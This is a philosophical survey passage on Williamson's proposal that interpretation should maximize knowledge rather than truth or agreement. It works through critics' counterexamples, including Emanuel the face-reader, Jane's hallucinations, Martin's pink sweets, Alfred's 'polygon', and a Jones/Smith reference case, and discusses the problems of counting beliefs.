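Maximizing truth favors interpreting Emanuel's beliefs as being about Elsie. Williamson called this "a descriptive theory of reference gone mad". On a descriptive theory, a word refers to whoever best fits what the speaker says, as in Wilson's treatment of "Caesar". Williamson thought it obvious that Emanuel has many beliefs about Celia, most of them false, and none about Elsie.

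Maximizing knowledge favors Celia, because Emanuel can see where she is standing and what she is wearing. His face-reading could not give him knowledge of Elsie's life, because he would have told the same story even if her life had been completely different.

Maximizing agreement gives the right answer, Celia, if the interpreter is a bystander who can see Celia and has never heard of Elsie. The bystander agrees with two of the sentences on the Celia reading and with none on the Elsie reading. An all-knowing interpreter agrees with two on the Celia reading and six on the Elsie reading, and so wrongly chooses Elsie. The bystander avoids this mistake because she knows less, like the visitor who had never heard of the silver.

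A holist may object that an interpreter shouldn't decide what "she" refers to from one occasion. McGlynn notes that the interpreter's first task might be to find a general rule by considering many uses of the pronoun. Emanuel usually uses "she" for his sister or a colleague, and much of what he says about them is true. An interpreter who maximizes truth might therefore adopt the rule that "she" refers to the woman he is attending to, and would then apply it to Celia. But adding an exception for the times when Emanuel is reading faces would make four more of his sentences true, so the interpreter would need some reason to reject contrived rules. McGlynn leaves the matter open, partly because the objection would count equally against his own examples. He also finds a modest reply in Williamson's book, that a single case can show which interpretation a principle favors when nothing else outweighs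 it. Emanuel's case does show this, and the result counts against truth maximization.

### The causal link and what comes through it

McGlynn divides Williamson's argument into two steps. The first is that truth maximization goes wrong because it ignores the causal link between Emanuel and Celia. Light from her face reaches his eyes, and he forms his beliefs by looking at her. The second step is that this link matters because Emanuel can gain knowledge about her through it. McGlynn accepts the first step and rejects the second.

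A purely causal theory of reference stops after the first step. It holds that "she" refers to Celia because she causes Emanuel to use the word. Williamson objected that many other things also cause him to use it. Celia's parents caused her to exist, a street lamp may be lighting her face, and an optician made the glasses through which he sees her. The causal theorist has to add that the connection must be of the right kind, but can say little about which kind that is. Williamson also objected that a causal theory does not explain how people can talk about things that don't seem to cause anything, such as the number seven.

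Williamson's rough suggestion is that a causal connection enables someone to refer to a thing exactly when it is also "a channel for the acquisition of knowledge" about that thing. By looking at Celia, Emanuel can learn where she is and what she is wearing, but almost nothing about her parents or his optician. Davidson selected the cause to which speaker and interpreter both respond. Williamson doesn't require anyone else to be looking at Celia, because on his view the relevant cause depends on what Emanuel himself is in a position to learn.

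The suggestion extends to numbers, because knowledge does not always require a causal link. A child who can add knows that seven and five make twelve, and she knows this only if her words refer to numbers. Accounting for reference to numbers is an advantage over the causal theory, but truth maximization shares it, since what the child says is also true.

Williamson's suggestion tells us something about which connections matter for reference, even though knowledge, by his own account, has no definition. A causal theorist might object that he has only replaced one unexplained phrase, the right kind of connection for reference, with another, the right kind of connection for knowledge. But we can often judge whether someone is well placed to learn something without having a definition of knowledge. For example, we can tell that Emanuel is well placed to learn the color of Celia's coat and badly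 placed to learn where Elsie grew up.

It is harder to establish that knowledge explains reference. Looking at Celia might enable Emanuel both to think about her and to learn about her, without the learning explaining how he can think about her. Williamson's wider view of the mind makes the explanation more natural. In Williamson's retrospective, two people who are exactly alike inside look at two different but indistinguishable wasps, and each thinks "This wasp is alive". Their thoughts are about different wasps, so what a thought is about depends partly on things outside the thinker. So does whether a person knows something, as with the woman looking at the weather on a screen. Since both reference and knowledge depend on how a thinker is connected with the world, one may well help to determine the other. McGlynn's counterexamples are meant to show that reference and knowledge can be separated,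 by describing people who refer to something through a causal link that gives them no knowledge of it.

### Quantum mechanics in the Stone Age

In the 2007 chapter, Williamson complained that Davidson's principle gives credit to an interpretation on which Stone Age people assent to many truths of quantum mechanics, provided that the interpretation fits the way their language builds sentences out of words. The proviso keeps the example from being trivial, because each word must have the same meaning in every sentence.

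Suppose a Stone Age group accepts 100 sentences. On the ordinary reading, these are about deer, rivers, weather and spirits; 70 are true, and the people know 60 of those. On the quantum reading, all 100 are true statements about electrons, and the people know none of them. An interpreter who maximizes truth would therefore choose the quantum reading, while one who maximizes knowledge would choose the ordinary reading.

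These beliefs about electrons would fall short of knowledge even though the laws of physics, and so the truth of the beliefs, could hardly have been different. Safety, as defined earlier, also requires that the subject could not easily have formed similar but false beliefs in a similar way. In McGlynn's arithmetic example, someone who guesses that 78 and 96 make 174 believes something that could not have been false, but could easily have guessed 173. Likewise, a group that picked up its sentences from stories and hunting could easily have accepted others that would be false on the quantum reading.

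This example supports the second step of Williamson's argument better than Emanuel's case does. Emanuel has no causal link with Elsie, so requiring a link would exclude her. Stone Age people did have causal links with electrons, because the electrons in every rock they picked up and every deer they saw helped to cause everything they said. But these links gave them no knowledge of electrons, which seems to be a large part of why it is absurd to interpret them as talking about electrons. A causal theorist can answer that the links were of the wrong kind, but would then have to say what was wrong with them.

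The objection has less force against Davidson than against a principle that only counts truths. Under his "just when" rule, people who say "Deer!" only when a deer is nearby can't be stating a law of physics, because the law is true whether or not a deer is there. His later principle of correspondence would also start by linking the sentence to the deer, since an interpreter standing beside the speakers would respond to it too. The problem remains for sentences that people accept whatever is happening around them, such as those in a story about how the world began.

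Sentences of that kind also show a limit of Williamson's principle. Suppose 30 of the group's sentences tell a creation story in words that occur nowhere else. The sentences are all false if the words are about spirits, and all true if they are about electrons. On either reading, the sentences express nothing the people know, so the knowledge scores are equal. Williamson's principle therefore favors neither reading, and something else has to decide between them.

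Real languages seldom isolate a story so completely. The spirits in it will probably walk, drink and live in rivers. To turn the story into quantum mechanics, an interpreter would have to give "walk" and "river" new meanings everywhere, and then the people would no longer know that their children had walked to the river. Their knowledge of ordinary things therefore helps to fix the meanings of words they also use in the story. But if "zelk" occurs only in "Orm is zelk", knowledge expressed in other sentences cannot help to fix its meaning. The silver reading then credits the islander with no additional knowledge, and neither does any other reading on which the sentence means something the islander could not have found out.

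### Massive ignorance without massive error

On the ordinary reading, the Stone Age group had no beliefs about electrons at all, so they were ignorant of the facts but not mistaken. Williamson gives an everyday example of ignorance without error. The number of books in his office at noon on 11 October 1999 was either even or odd, but he did not count them and nobody else ever will. Nobody will ever know which it was, but nobody needs to have a false belief about it. There are endless truths like this, and no interpretation could credit a human being with knowing more than a tiny share of them, so maximizing knowledge is compatible with massive ignorance.

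Massive error is different because it concerns beliefs that people do have, and the interpretation determines what those beliefs are. If one interpretation makes nearly all of a group's beliefs false and a second makes many of them knowledge, Williamson's principle favors the second. He concluded in 2007 that once our ancestors believed anything, however simple, they must also have known something, and remarked that archaeology gives no reason to doubt this.

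But an interpretation that maximizes knowledge may still attribute very little of it. Emanuel's best score was two out of eight, and his other six beliefs were false. An interpretation that gave someone five pieces of knowledge and 95 errors would still maximize knowledge if no other interpretation gave more. Jackman's Aristotle case raised the same difficulty for Wilson's rule. To conclude that most beliefs are true, Williamson needs the further claim that believers are usually in a good position to learn about the things they think about. That claim is plausible for creatures that can see, touch and remember, but it doesn't follow from the principle.

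Williamson wanted this conclusion to answer what he called judgment skepticism, the view that we systematically misapply some ordinary concept. Terry Horgan, for example, has argued that strictly speaking there are no mountains, and Paul Churchland that there are no beliefs or desires. Williamson found this skepticism harder to dismiss than the suggestion that we are brains in vats, because other cultures may actually have made mistakes on the scale the skeptic describes. To trust ourselves and not them would look like "special pleading on our own behalf", so he wanted a reason to expect anyone's beliefs to tend to be true. He rejected evolutionary explanations because they assume what they should explain, and appealed instead to knowledge maximization, while granting that it does not explain how we know any particular thing. McGlynn doubts that there is a single kind of skeptic to answer.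 Some people do infer from the errors of other cultures that we are probably wrong too, but Horgan argues that vague objects would be incoherent and that mountains would have to be vague, and Churchland argues that our everyday psychology is a failing theory. A general tendency for beliefs to be true doesn't show where either of these arguments goes wrong.

### If we already know what Emanuel believes

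Emanuel's case seems to show that knowledge is a better standard than true belief. Al-Khalfa points out that this depends on what the interpreter has to work out. Suppose we already know what Emanuel believes and want to know only what his word "she" refers to. He has eight beliefs about Celia, two true and six false, and none about Elsie. If "she" referred to Elsie, six of his sentences would be true, but none would express anything he believes. So counting the true beliefs his sentences express favors Celia, two to none, and counting the knowledge they express gives the same result.

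The result depends on what we count. Counting true sentences still favors Elsie, by six to two. Minimizing the false beliefs that his sentences express also favors her, since they would express six false beliefs if "she" referred to Celia and none if it referred to Elsie. Of these four methods, only maximizing true beliefs and maximizing knowledge favor Celia.

Al-Khalfa recognizes that Williamson and Davidson had a larger project, in which the interpreter has to determine beliefs and meanings together. For that project, Emanuel's case still counts against maximizing truth. We cannot begin by saying that he has no beliefs about Elsie, because the principle is supposed to settle whether he has any. But if we only want to know what a word refers to, the case gives us no reason to prefer knowledge to true belief.

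Maximizing knowledge and maximizing true belief can favor different interpretations even when we take the subject's beliefs as given. As Al-Khalfa notes, such a case needs one reading on which the subject's sentences express many true beliefs that aren't knowledge, and another on which they express fewer true beliefs that are. Suppose a man knows that his neighbor, Vera, keeps bees, plays the cello and has a brother. He mistakes a stranger on a railway platform for Vera. He knows that the woman he sees is on the platform, and by studying her face he forms five more beliefs, which are true of her by luck. He puts all his beliefs about both women into sentences with the name "Vera". None of what he believes about one woman is true of the other. If "Vera" refers to the neighbor, his sentences express three true beliefs, all of them knowledge. If it refers to the stranger, they express six true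 beliefs, only one of which is knowledge. He learned the name from his neighbor, and it surely still refers to her, so the right reading is the one that maximizes knowledge, not the one that maximizes true belief.

However, maximizing knowledge gives the wrong answer if the case is changed slightly. If the man had followed the stranger for an hour and learned those five facts about her properly, interpreting "Vera" as her name would give him more true beliefs and more knowledge, by six to three in each case, but "Vera" would still be his neighbor's name. Al-Khalfa develops cases like this against both standards, and so does not try to decide which is worse.

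These examples also don't rule out the view that interpretation should maximize reasonable belief rather than knowledge. Emanuel's guesses about the life story were unreasonable as well as lucky, and Stone Age people had neither knowledge of quantum mechanics nor reason to believe it. Siantonas concludes that we make most sense of people when we interpret them as believing well, which may differ from believing truly. This conclusion is compatible with both Williamson's view and that of Robert Williams, who holds that we should interpret people as being as rational as possible. To choose between these two views using examples, we would need cases in which people reasonably believe something without knowing it.

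## Cases of reference without knowledge

If knowledge fixes content, nobody should be able to think about a particular person while knowing nothing about her. McGlynn argues that people can, starting from a variation on Emanuel's case that Williamson discussed in 2007.

### When Emanuel knows Elsie

In the original case, Emanuel had never heard of Elsie, the woman whose life happened to match the story he made up about Celia. Suppose instead that Elsie is an old friend, and that he knows all six of these facts about her, including that she grew up on a farm. He looks at Celia and guesses the same six things about her from her face, without thinking of Elsie. His word "she" surely still refers to Celia. But if it referred to Elsie, his six guesses would express facts he knows, so interpreting "she" as Elsie now seems to give him more knowledge as well as more true beliefs, by six to two.

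Williamson answered that the guesses would not express knowledge even if "she" referred to Elsie, because they are "not causally based on his independent knowledge of Elsie". Emanuel knows that Elsie grew up on a farm because she told him. But when he thinks "She grew up on a farm", he is relying on the shape of Celia's jaw, which could as easily have suggested a childhood in the city. The interpreter therefore has to count only judgments that are themselves knowledge, even if the subject knows the same facts in some other way. Counted this way, Elsie's score falls to zero, while Celia's is two.

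That reply works because Emanuel knows two things about Celia, and McGlynn changes the case so that he knows neither. In McGlynn's version, Emanuel doesn't realize he is looking at Celia's reflection, and apart from the life story he makes only one judgment, "She is standing in front of me", which is false of both Celia and Elsie. He has no knowledge on either reading, so Williamson's principle favors neither, yet it is natural to say that he is thinking about Celia. The causal and other facts seem to settle whom he is thinking about by themselves, and McGlynn wonders why we shouldn't say the same about the original case.

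The mirror case works only if Emanuel makes very few judgments. People can learn a lot from a reflection. If he also judged that the woman was wearing a green coat, he would know it, so taking him to refer to Celia would credit him with one piece of knowledge and the alternative would credit him with none. McGlynn concedes that it may not be legitimate to stipulate that Emanuel makes no such judgment, so he offers another case, in which the subject can make as many judgments as she likes.

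### Jane and the hallucinations

Jane is taking part in a trial of a powerful hallucinogenic drug. Sitting in her cubicle, she seems to see several people. Only one of them is real, a woman named Helen who is standing several feet away and looks no more solid than the others. Jane knows that the drug will make her hallucinate. Even so, she keeps her attention on Helen and judges "She is beautiful", "She is freckled" and "She has green eyes", all of which are true of Helen. McGlynn calls the case Hallucinogen, and his argument from it has six steps:

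1. When Jane thinks "She is freckled", the word "she" refers to Helen.
2. Jane could easily have attended to a hallucinated figure instead and made a similar judgment in a similar way.
3. That judgment would not have been true.
4. A belief is knowledge only if, in all nearby situations, the similar beliefs that the person forms on a similar basis are true.
5. So Jane does not know that Helen is freckled, or anything else that she judges about Helen by looking at her.
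6. So Jane has no more knowledge if "she" refers to Helen than if it refers to someone else, and maximizing knowledge cannot be what makes Helen the right answer.

The argument depends on the exact form of the safety condition in step 4. Helen has freckles in every nearby situation, so Jane could not easily have been wrong in believing, of Helen, that she is freckled. Her belief would therefore be safe under a condition that covered only that belief. McGlynn's condition also covers what Jane would have believed about the other figures, just as it covered the other answers that someone guessing at a sum might have given.

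The condition also requires the nearby beliefs to be true, not just to avoid being false. If Jane had attended to a hallucination, her "she" might have referred to nobody, and some philosophers would then consider her judgment neither true nor false. McGlynn prefers a different view, but he words the condition so that the argument succeeds on either. The requirement fits the idea of safety, which concerns how dependably someone gets things right, because a person whose thought is about nobody hasn't gotten anything right.

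The case resembles a well-known example in which a driver looks at the only real barn in an area full of barn facades. Anyone who thinks the driver knows he is looking at a barn can say that Jane knows about Helen's freckles and reject step 4. Williamson cannot easily do this because, as McGlynn points out, he has published an almost identical safety condition.

McGlynn has another reason for denying that Jane has knowledge. Her information about the drug is an undercutting defeater, which means that it gives her grounds to distrust her eyes, even when they happen to be right. By itself, this reason would be weaker against Williamson. Siantonas describes a party guest who sees a red beanbag. Her usually honest host falsely tells her that a trick bulb would make any bag there look red, but she gives this no thought and still believes that the bag is red. Her belief is unreasonable, but she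 could not easily have been wrong about the color, and on a view that Maria Lasonen-Aarnio has defended, she still knows it. Nobody can defend the claim that Jane knows in this way, because she could easily have been wrong.

The defeater makes Jane's beliefs unreasonable, so the case is also a problem for the view that interpretation should maximize reasonable belief. If nobody had told her about the drug, her beliefs would have been reasonable but still unsafe, and maximizing knowledge might have favored a different interpretation from maximizing reasonable belief.

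McGlynn also uses the case against Williamson's claim that causal connections allow reference exactly when they are channels for knowledge. He accepts that a connection through which we can learn about a thing also lets us refer to it. But the light from Helen lets Jane refer to her without learning anything about her, so not every connection that allows reference is a channel for knowledge.

A referee suggested to McGlynn that the claim might hold for types of connection. We normally gain knowledge about a person by seeing them across a room, so perhaps seeing someone allows us to refer to them even on the rare occasions when we gain none. McGlynn finds this version harder to attack but doubts that it explains much. Jane's link with Helen belongs to two types: seeing someone, which normally gives knowledge, and seeing someone among hallucinations, which does not. A defender would have to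 say which type matters, and causal theorists have the same problem when they speak of the right kind of connection. The suggestion is also empty if the normal cases are defined as those in which people gain knowledge.

Siantonas replies more effectively that step 6 shows less than it seems to, because Jane has just as much knowledge if "she" refers to Helen as if it refers to someone else. Truth maximization gave the wrong referent in Emanuel's case, whereas knowledge maximization gives no referent in Jane's. It therefore needs a way to break ties, and Williamson had already suggested one in answer to another critic.

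### Two pink sweets

M. G. F. Martin's objection, in *Reupholstering a discipline* (2009), uses the example of someone looking at two exactly similar pink sweets, one on the left and one on the right. She sees both equally well, but she is thinking only of the left one when she thinks "That's pink", and she thinks nothing else. Whether "that" refers to the left sweet or the right one, she knows that it is pink. Both readings therefore attribute one piece of knowledge to her, although only one of them is correct.

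In *Replies to Ichikawa, Martin and Weinberg*, Williamson (2009) denied that the two sweets are on a par in every way. If someone asked her which one she meant, she would say the one on the left. If she then thought "That's furthest to the left", she would express knowledge only on the correct reading. In Martin's case nobody asks her, and Williamson admitted that his book had not stated the principle in terms of what people would know. He filled the gap by appealing to naturalness, the idea that some relations reflect real similarities between cases while others group cases arbitrarily. He expects knowledge and reference to be fairly natural relations. The case in which someone asks her begins exactly like the case in which nobody does, so it would be arbitrary if her thought were about the left sweet when a question was coming and about the right sweet when it was not.

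Williamson also suggested that a mental file might connect her thought with the left sweet before anyone asks. She opens this file, a temporary place for collecting information about one thing, when she starts using "that". The file's main causal connection is with the left sweet, so she could use it to learn more about that sweet, even if she never does. The sweet's color need not have caused her thought, since she might have first thought "They are both pink" and then inferred "That's pink" about the left one. If nothing like this is happening, he thought, it is no longer clear that she is thinking about the left sweet, and her "that" may refer to nothing.

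Siantonas turns this reply into a principle with two parts. The correct interpretation is the one on which the subject knows the most. If several tie, the correct one is the one on which the subject knows the most in nearby situations. The second part settles Martin's case, so it is a problem only for the simple principle. The second part seems to settle Jane's case too, because if she had not taken the drug, she would have known that Helen was freckled.

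### Whether nearby knowledge explains reference

McGlynn foresaw this use of Williamson's reply and admitted that he had no counterexample to it. He objected that it leaves the connection between reference and knowledge "so diluted" that its importance is unclear. Someone could agree that we refer only to things we might have known about and still deny that knowledge has any special role in reference. The weaker principle also no longer supports the conclusion that Williamson wanted to use against skeptics, because people's actual beliefs may not tend to be true even if they could have had knowledge.

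The complaint about skepticism applies to a principle that mentions only possible knowledge. The two-part version still maximizes actual knowledge and uses nearby situations only to break ties, so it supports the same limited confidence in people's actual beliefs as the simple principle did.

The complaint about explanation is more serious, and Siantonas sharpens it before answering. Jane cannot know anything about Helen unless she can think about her. If she is thinking about Helen, whatever makes that so, there will be situations in which she goes on to know something about her. Her nearby knowledge might therefore result from her referring to Helen, in which case it could not explain why she refers to her.

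Siantonas answers by comparing Jane with a face-reader like Emanuel. This time, the life story happens to fit a nurse who is out of sight on the same street, and who once helped with the plastic surgery that shaped the face he is looking at. She is one of the causes of his beliefs, but he isn't thinking about her. He could easily meet her, but he would then open a new mental file for her. When Jane's drug wears off, by contrast, she will keep adding beliefs about Helen to the file she already has, and those beliefs will be knowledge. So it is a close possibility that Jane's existing file will come to contain knowledge of Helen, but a remote one that the face-reader's will come to contain knowledge of the nurse. Siantonas thinks this explanation is much more informative than saying that only one of the causal links is of the right kind.

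It is more informative, but a causal theorist could borrow most of it. Helen differs from the nurse because Helen's appearance supplies the file with information and would continue to do so, and we can state that fact without mentioning knowledge.

Another of Siantonas's examples is harder for a causal theory to explain. Suppose someone uses the name "Princeling" for the next child born into the British line of succession. The name seems to refer to that child, even though the child has not caused any of the speaker's beliefs. The speaker also knows something true only of that child, namely that Princeling will be the next child born into the succession. A theory on which names refer to whoever fits a description would handle Princeling equally well, but it gave the wrong result about Emanuel.

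### Ties at no knowledge

Siantonas himself doubts that the tie-breaker handles Jane's case as well as Martin's case of the sweets. In Martin's case, each of two readings gives the subject a piece of knowledge, and nearby situations only have to decide between them. In Jane's case, no reading of "she" gives Jane any knowledge. Reading "she" as Helen does no better in this respect than reading it as any other woman in the world, so the choice of Helen has to rest entirely on what Jane knows in nearby situations.

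This creates a difficulty because Williamson also wanted a lack of knowledge to explain why some thoughts fail to refer. Siantonas gives the example of a brain that has spent decades in a vat, having artificially stimulated experiences. It seems to see a tall woman and thinks "She's tall". By coincidence, a tall woman called Sally is standing in front of the vat. The brain is surely not thinking about Sally, and Williamson's explanation is that it knows nothing about her. But Jane knows nothing about Helen either. If Jane can refer to Helen because she would know about Helen in slightly different circumstances, Williamson has to explain why similar reasoning does not show that the brain can refer to Sally.

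Siantonas uses a case he calls Hyper-Hallucinogen to rule out the obvious explanation, which is that Jane's drug will soon wear off, while putting a brain back into a body is very difficult. In this case, the drug also cuts off the visual centers of Jane's brain from her eyes. She still seems to see a freckled woman, and Helen is still standing there with her freckles, but Helen now plays no part in causing the experience. Siantonas judges that Jane is no longer thinking about Helen, even though this drug could wear off as easily as the other one.

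Mental files may not help here. If the hallucinated woman looked enough like Helen, Jane might not notice when her sight came back, and she would keep adding beliefs to the same file. Those beliefs would be knowledge about Helen, so the tie-breaker would wrongly make Helen the person Jane had been thinking about all along. A defender could reply that the earlier file had no causal connection with Helen, but then the causal connection would be deciding the case, as McGlynn said. Hyper-Hallucinogen therefore counts against the repaired principle as well as the simple one. Siantonas treats the problem as unsolved and tries to solve it with his own theory, on which the best interpretation is the one that gives the subject the best dispositions to know.

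### A word that changes its meaning

In the cases of Jane and the sweets, the simple principle gives no answer. Dohrn, in *Interpretive Charity and Content Externalism*, describes a case in which it gives a definite answer that conflicts with ordinary practice. He criticizes the combination of Williamson's principle with externalism about content, which Williamson also accepts. Externalists hold that what a person's words and thoughts are about depends partly on things outside that person, including how others in their community use the words.

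Alfred is a mathematician who learned the word "polygon" when everyone around him used it for any closed flat figure with straight sides. Over the years, his community comes to use it only for such figures with five or more sides. Alfred doesn't notice and still says "Triangles are polygons". According to externalists, once enough time has passed, we would interpret his word "polygon" in the new sense and say that he falsely believes that triangles are polygons in that sense.

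Suppose Alfred accepts four sentences saying that triangles, squares, pentagons and hexagons are polygons. He knows all four things if his word "polygon" has its old meaning, but if it has the new meaning, he knows only two and is wrong about the others. Maximizing knowledge therefore favors the old meaning, and Dohrn notes that maximizing true belief does too.

Dohrn adapts a case from the philosopher Tyler Burge that doesn't depend on a change in the language. A man who knows a good deal about sofas also believes that broad, overstuffed armchairs are sofas. If his word "sofa" covered those armchairs too, he would have more knowledge, but we normally say that he is wrong about what sofas are.

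Dohrn considers several replies to this case. One is that Alfred lacks knowledge even on the old reading, because he relies on a false belief about what "polygon" means in his language. Following Burge, Dohrn answers that people generally reason about things, not words. Alfred thinks that triangles are polygons because of what he knows about their sides. If someone told him about the new usage, he would stop saying so, but he would not have learned anything new about triangles. On the old reading, he also has some false beliefs about what his neighbors mean, though these could be too few to cancel the gain in knowledge. Naturalness doesn't decide between the readings, since both meanings are perfectly natural.

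A more promising response is to maximize the knowledge of the whole community. Williamson wrote, in a passage that Al-Khalfa quotes, that the meanings of words in a public language are determined "not individually but socially". Dohrn objects that a community's knowledge depends on what its members know, so giving Alfred his old meaning back could still increase the total.

Whether this objection succeeds depends on whether Alfred may have a meaning of his own. Suppose 99 other people accept that pentagons and hexagons are polygons and that triangles and squares are not.

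| Meaning of "polygon" | Alfred knows | The other 99 know | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old meaning for everyone | 4 | 99 × 2 = 198 | 202 |
| New meaning for everyone | 2 | 99 × 4 = 396 | 398 |
| Old for Alfred, new for the rest | 4 | 99 × 4 = 396 | 400 |

If everyone must share one meaning, the new one easily yields the most knowledge, though Dohrn is right that letting Alfred have his own would add to the total. Williamson can therefore avoid the objection by requiring speakers of a public language to share its meanings. But he then needs a reason for counting Alfred as a speaker of that language, and the natural one is that Alfred intends to use the word as other people do. Williamson gave this reason himself in a passage that Dohrn quotes, about English speakers who deny that a man who has lived with a partner for years without marrying is a bachelor. He wrote that we take them to be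 mistaken about bachelors because they intend us to give their words the normal English meanings.

This intention concerns whose usage Alfred defers to, not how much he knows. Dohrn concludes that charity has to be balanced against a separate presumption that people's words have their public meanings. Williamson's principle allows this, since it applies only when other things are equal, but then something besides knowledge helps to fix what Alfred believes. Breaking ties by nearby knowledge makes no difference, because Alfred's case is not a tie. Returning to agreement would not help either, since an interpreter who knows some geometry agrees with all four of Alfred's sentences on the old reading and with only two on the new one.

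## What is counted when charity is maximized

The islander, Emanuel and Alfred each came with a short list of sentences, so we could score an interpretation by simple counting. We have no such list for real people, so before we can say that one interpretation gives someone more agreement, true belief or knowledge than another, we need to know what counts as one belief and how to combine many beliefs into a total. McGlynn also understands Williamson's proposal as a simple count, but counting raises problems whether the standard is agreement, truth or knowledge.

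### Beliefs that are hard to count

Jackman uses an example to show that we cannot count everything a person is committed to. Someone who accepts that John has exactly three dogs would also agree, if asked, that he has more than one dog, more than two, fewer than four, fewer than five and so on without end. Suppose fewer than fifty sheep graze on each hill, and the islander accepts that fewer than fifty graze on Orm. She would also accept that there are fewer than fifty-one, fewer than fifty-two and so on. If each of these is a separate belief, her truth score is infinite whichever hill "Orm" refers to. The two totals are the same size, so the spring and the chapel no longer make any difference. The agreement and knowledge scores fail in the same way if the interpreter shares these beliefs and the islander knows them to be true.

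This was why Davidson suggested replacing "maximize" with "optimize". In a passage that *The Measure of Knowledge* (Treanor 2013) quotes, he noted that there are infinitely many sentences. But changing the word doesn't supply a measure. Jackman points out that the economist Amartya Sen uses "optimize" for the more demanding task. In Sen's sense, maximizing means choosing an option that no alternative beats, which is possible even if some options cannot be compared, while optimizing means finding one that beats all the others.

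We could avoid infinite totals by counting only what a person has thought about, but we would still have to divide those thoughts into separate beliefs. Treanor quotes the philosopher Michael Williams, who believes that his dog is in the garden and wonders whether he has separate beliefs that it is not in the house and not in Siberia. David Lewis suggested that beliefs may be more like a map than a list. Any piece of a map that shows one suburb to the east of another also shows something about their sizes and shapes, so no piece shows exactly one fact. Robert Stalnaker objected that this concerns only how the mind stores information, since we can learn many things even from a single map. Treanor replies that what we learn from the map may be just as hard to divide.

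Even if we could count beliefs, the total might not measure how much someone knows. Treanor imagines one man who learns everything in a thirty-volume encyclopedia, and another who spends his life in a windowless room memorizing readings from a tape measure. The second man learns at least as many truths, but the first surely knows far more. Treanor's explanation is that the first man's picture of the world resembles the world much more closely. If this is right, an interpretation that maximizes the number of things a subject knows may not maximize how much the subject knows.

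Weighting truths by how much they tell us about the world would make Williamson's Stone Age example an even bigger problem for truth maximization. A law about electrons tells us more than the location of one deer, so the quantum reading would lead by a wider margin.

### Number, proportion and weight

Maximizing the number of true beliefs and maximizing the proportion that are true can favor different interpretations when the interpreter must also decide which utterances express beliefs. Suppose a fisherman makes ten statements, nine of them true, and later recites twenty lines. The lines may be a nonsense song that expresses no beliefs, or they may be statements about the sea, eight of them true and twelve false.

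| | The lines are a song | The lines are statements |
|---|---|---|
| True beliefs | 9 | 17 |
| False beliefs | 1 | 13 |
| Proportion true | 90% | 57% |

Counting true beliefs favors taking the lines as statements, even though most of them would be false. The interpreter can raise the count by attributing more beliefs, because each extra truth adds to it and extra errors don't lower it. Counting knowledge has the same effect if the fisherman would know at least one of the extra truths, and so does counting agreement if the interpreter believes at least one of them.

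Taking the proportion removes this reward but creates the opposite one. An interpreter could treat everything the fisherman says as song except for one safe remark about the weather, which would make the fisherman right 100% of the time. Treanor's *The Proper Work of the Intellect* discusses an example from Wayne Riggs that shows the same problem. One factory inspector approves a single widget all year, and it works. Another approves 100,000, of which 10,000 are defective. The first has the better proportion, but the second has approved 90,000 working widgets. Riggs says that which inspector did better depends on how much the company minds a defect compared with how much it values a working widget.

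An interpreter could also subtract points for false beliefs. If each true belief adds one point and each false one subtracts *w* points, the song reading scores 9 − *w* and the statement reading scores 17 − 13*w*. The song reading scores higher if *w* is greater than two-thirds, but the idea of charity doesn't determine the value of *w*.

The overall proportion of truths can also be high when errors are concentrated in one area. In *Charity and Error-Theoretic Nominalism*, Båve considers the view that numbers do not exist and that much of what people say about them is therefore untrue. An interpretation could make most of people's sentences about numbers untrue and still make a high proportion of their sentences true overall. To rule this out, charity would have to require a high proportion of truths for each word. Båve objects that this would be too strict, since the Vikings accepted many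 sentences about Odin and few of them can have been true.

Jackman prefers to weight beliefs by how firmly the subject holds them. One belief has more weight than another if the subject would keep it and give up the other on learning that one of them was false. The method can handle infinitely many consequences, because "John has exactly three dogs" weighs as much as all the claims about dogs that follow from it. The weights may still not produce a complete ranking, since someone might keep A over B, B over C, and C over A. Jackman accepts that what the person means may then be indeterminate.

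These weights also offer an answer to cases like that of Alfred and his polygons. In another of Burge's examples, a man thinks he has arthritis in his thigh, although arthritis affects only joints. He relies on what doctors tell him about arthritis and accepts their corrections, which shows he is committed to using the word as they do. Jackman argues that this commitment can outweigh his belief that he has arthritis in his thigh.

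It is less clear that knowledge maximization should use the same weights. People sometimes hold their most poorly supported beliefs most firmly. If a man would give up almost anything else before his faith in a prophecy, weighting by firmness gives the interpreter a strong reason to choose an interpretation on which the prophecy is true, even though the man doesn't know that it is.

### Jones and the man raking leaves

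Al-Khalfa tests knowledge maximization without solving these problems, by giving a speaker a finite list of sentences and stipulating what he knows. The interpreter only has to work out what a name refers to. In a case adapted from Saul Kripke, the speaker meets a butcher at the market who introduces himself as Jones. The next day he sees another man, Smith, raking leaves in the distance, mistakes him for Jones, and accepts "Jones is raking leaves". If Jones is at home asleep, the sentence is false, so the name still refers to Jones, though in a loose sense the speaker is talking about Smith. When the speaker looks at the man with the rake and thinks "this guy", he refers to Smith.

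He accepts eight sentences and knows four things: that Jones is Jones, that Smith is Smith, that Smith is raking leaves and that Jones was at the market. The table shows which of these four things each sentence expresses on the two readings of "Jones".

| Sentence the speaker accepts | If "Jones" is Jones | If "Jones" is Smith |
|---|---|---|
| Jones is Jones | Jones is Jones | Smith is Smith |
| This guy is this guy | Smith is Smith | Smith is Smith |
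| Jones is this guy | – | Smith is Smith |
| This guy is Jones | – | Smith is Smith |
| Jones is raking leaves | – | Smith is raking leaves |
| This guy is raking leaves | Smith is raking leaves | Smith is raking leaves |
| Jones was at the market | Jones was at the market | – |
| This guy was at the market | – | – |
| **Sentences that express knowledge** | 4 | 6 |
| **Distinct things known that they express** | 4 | 2 |

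Counting sentences favors Smith as the referent of "Jones", which is wrong. Because the speaker thinks Jones and the man with the rake are the same person, for each thing he learns about Smith he accepts two sentences, one with "this guy" and one with "Jones". If "Jones" refers to Smith, both sentences express something he knows. Learning more about Smith makes the problem worse, though it should not change whom "Jones" refers to. Al-Khalfa imagines that a painter has asked the speaker to memorize how Jones looks and moves, and that he studies Smith by mistake. Each new fact about Smith adds one point if "Jones" refers to Jones and two if it refers to Smith. After three new facts, the scores are 7 for Jones and 12 for Smith.

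If we count distinct things known, the Jones reading wins by 4 to 2 at first and by 7 to 5 after the three new facts. The Smith reading no longer gains from repetition, and it loses the speaker's knowledge that Jones was at the market, since on that reading no sentence expresses it. This method works only if "Jones is raking leaves" and "This guy is raking leaves" have the same content when both are about Smith, which Al-Khalfa grants.

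### Two ties

The second method works only if the speaker has no other way to refer to Jones. Suppose he also thinks of the man he met as "that guy", and accepts "That guy was at the market". He can now express all his knowledge about Jones without the name, so the Smith reading loses nothing and the two readings tie at 7 to 7. Even reading "Jones" as referring to the Eiffel Tower wouldn't lower the score. Going back to counting sentences doesn't help, because that still favors Smith, by 14 to 11.

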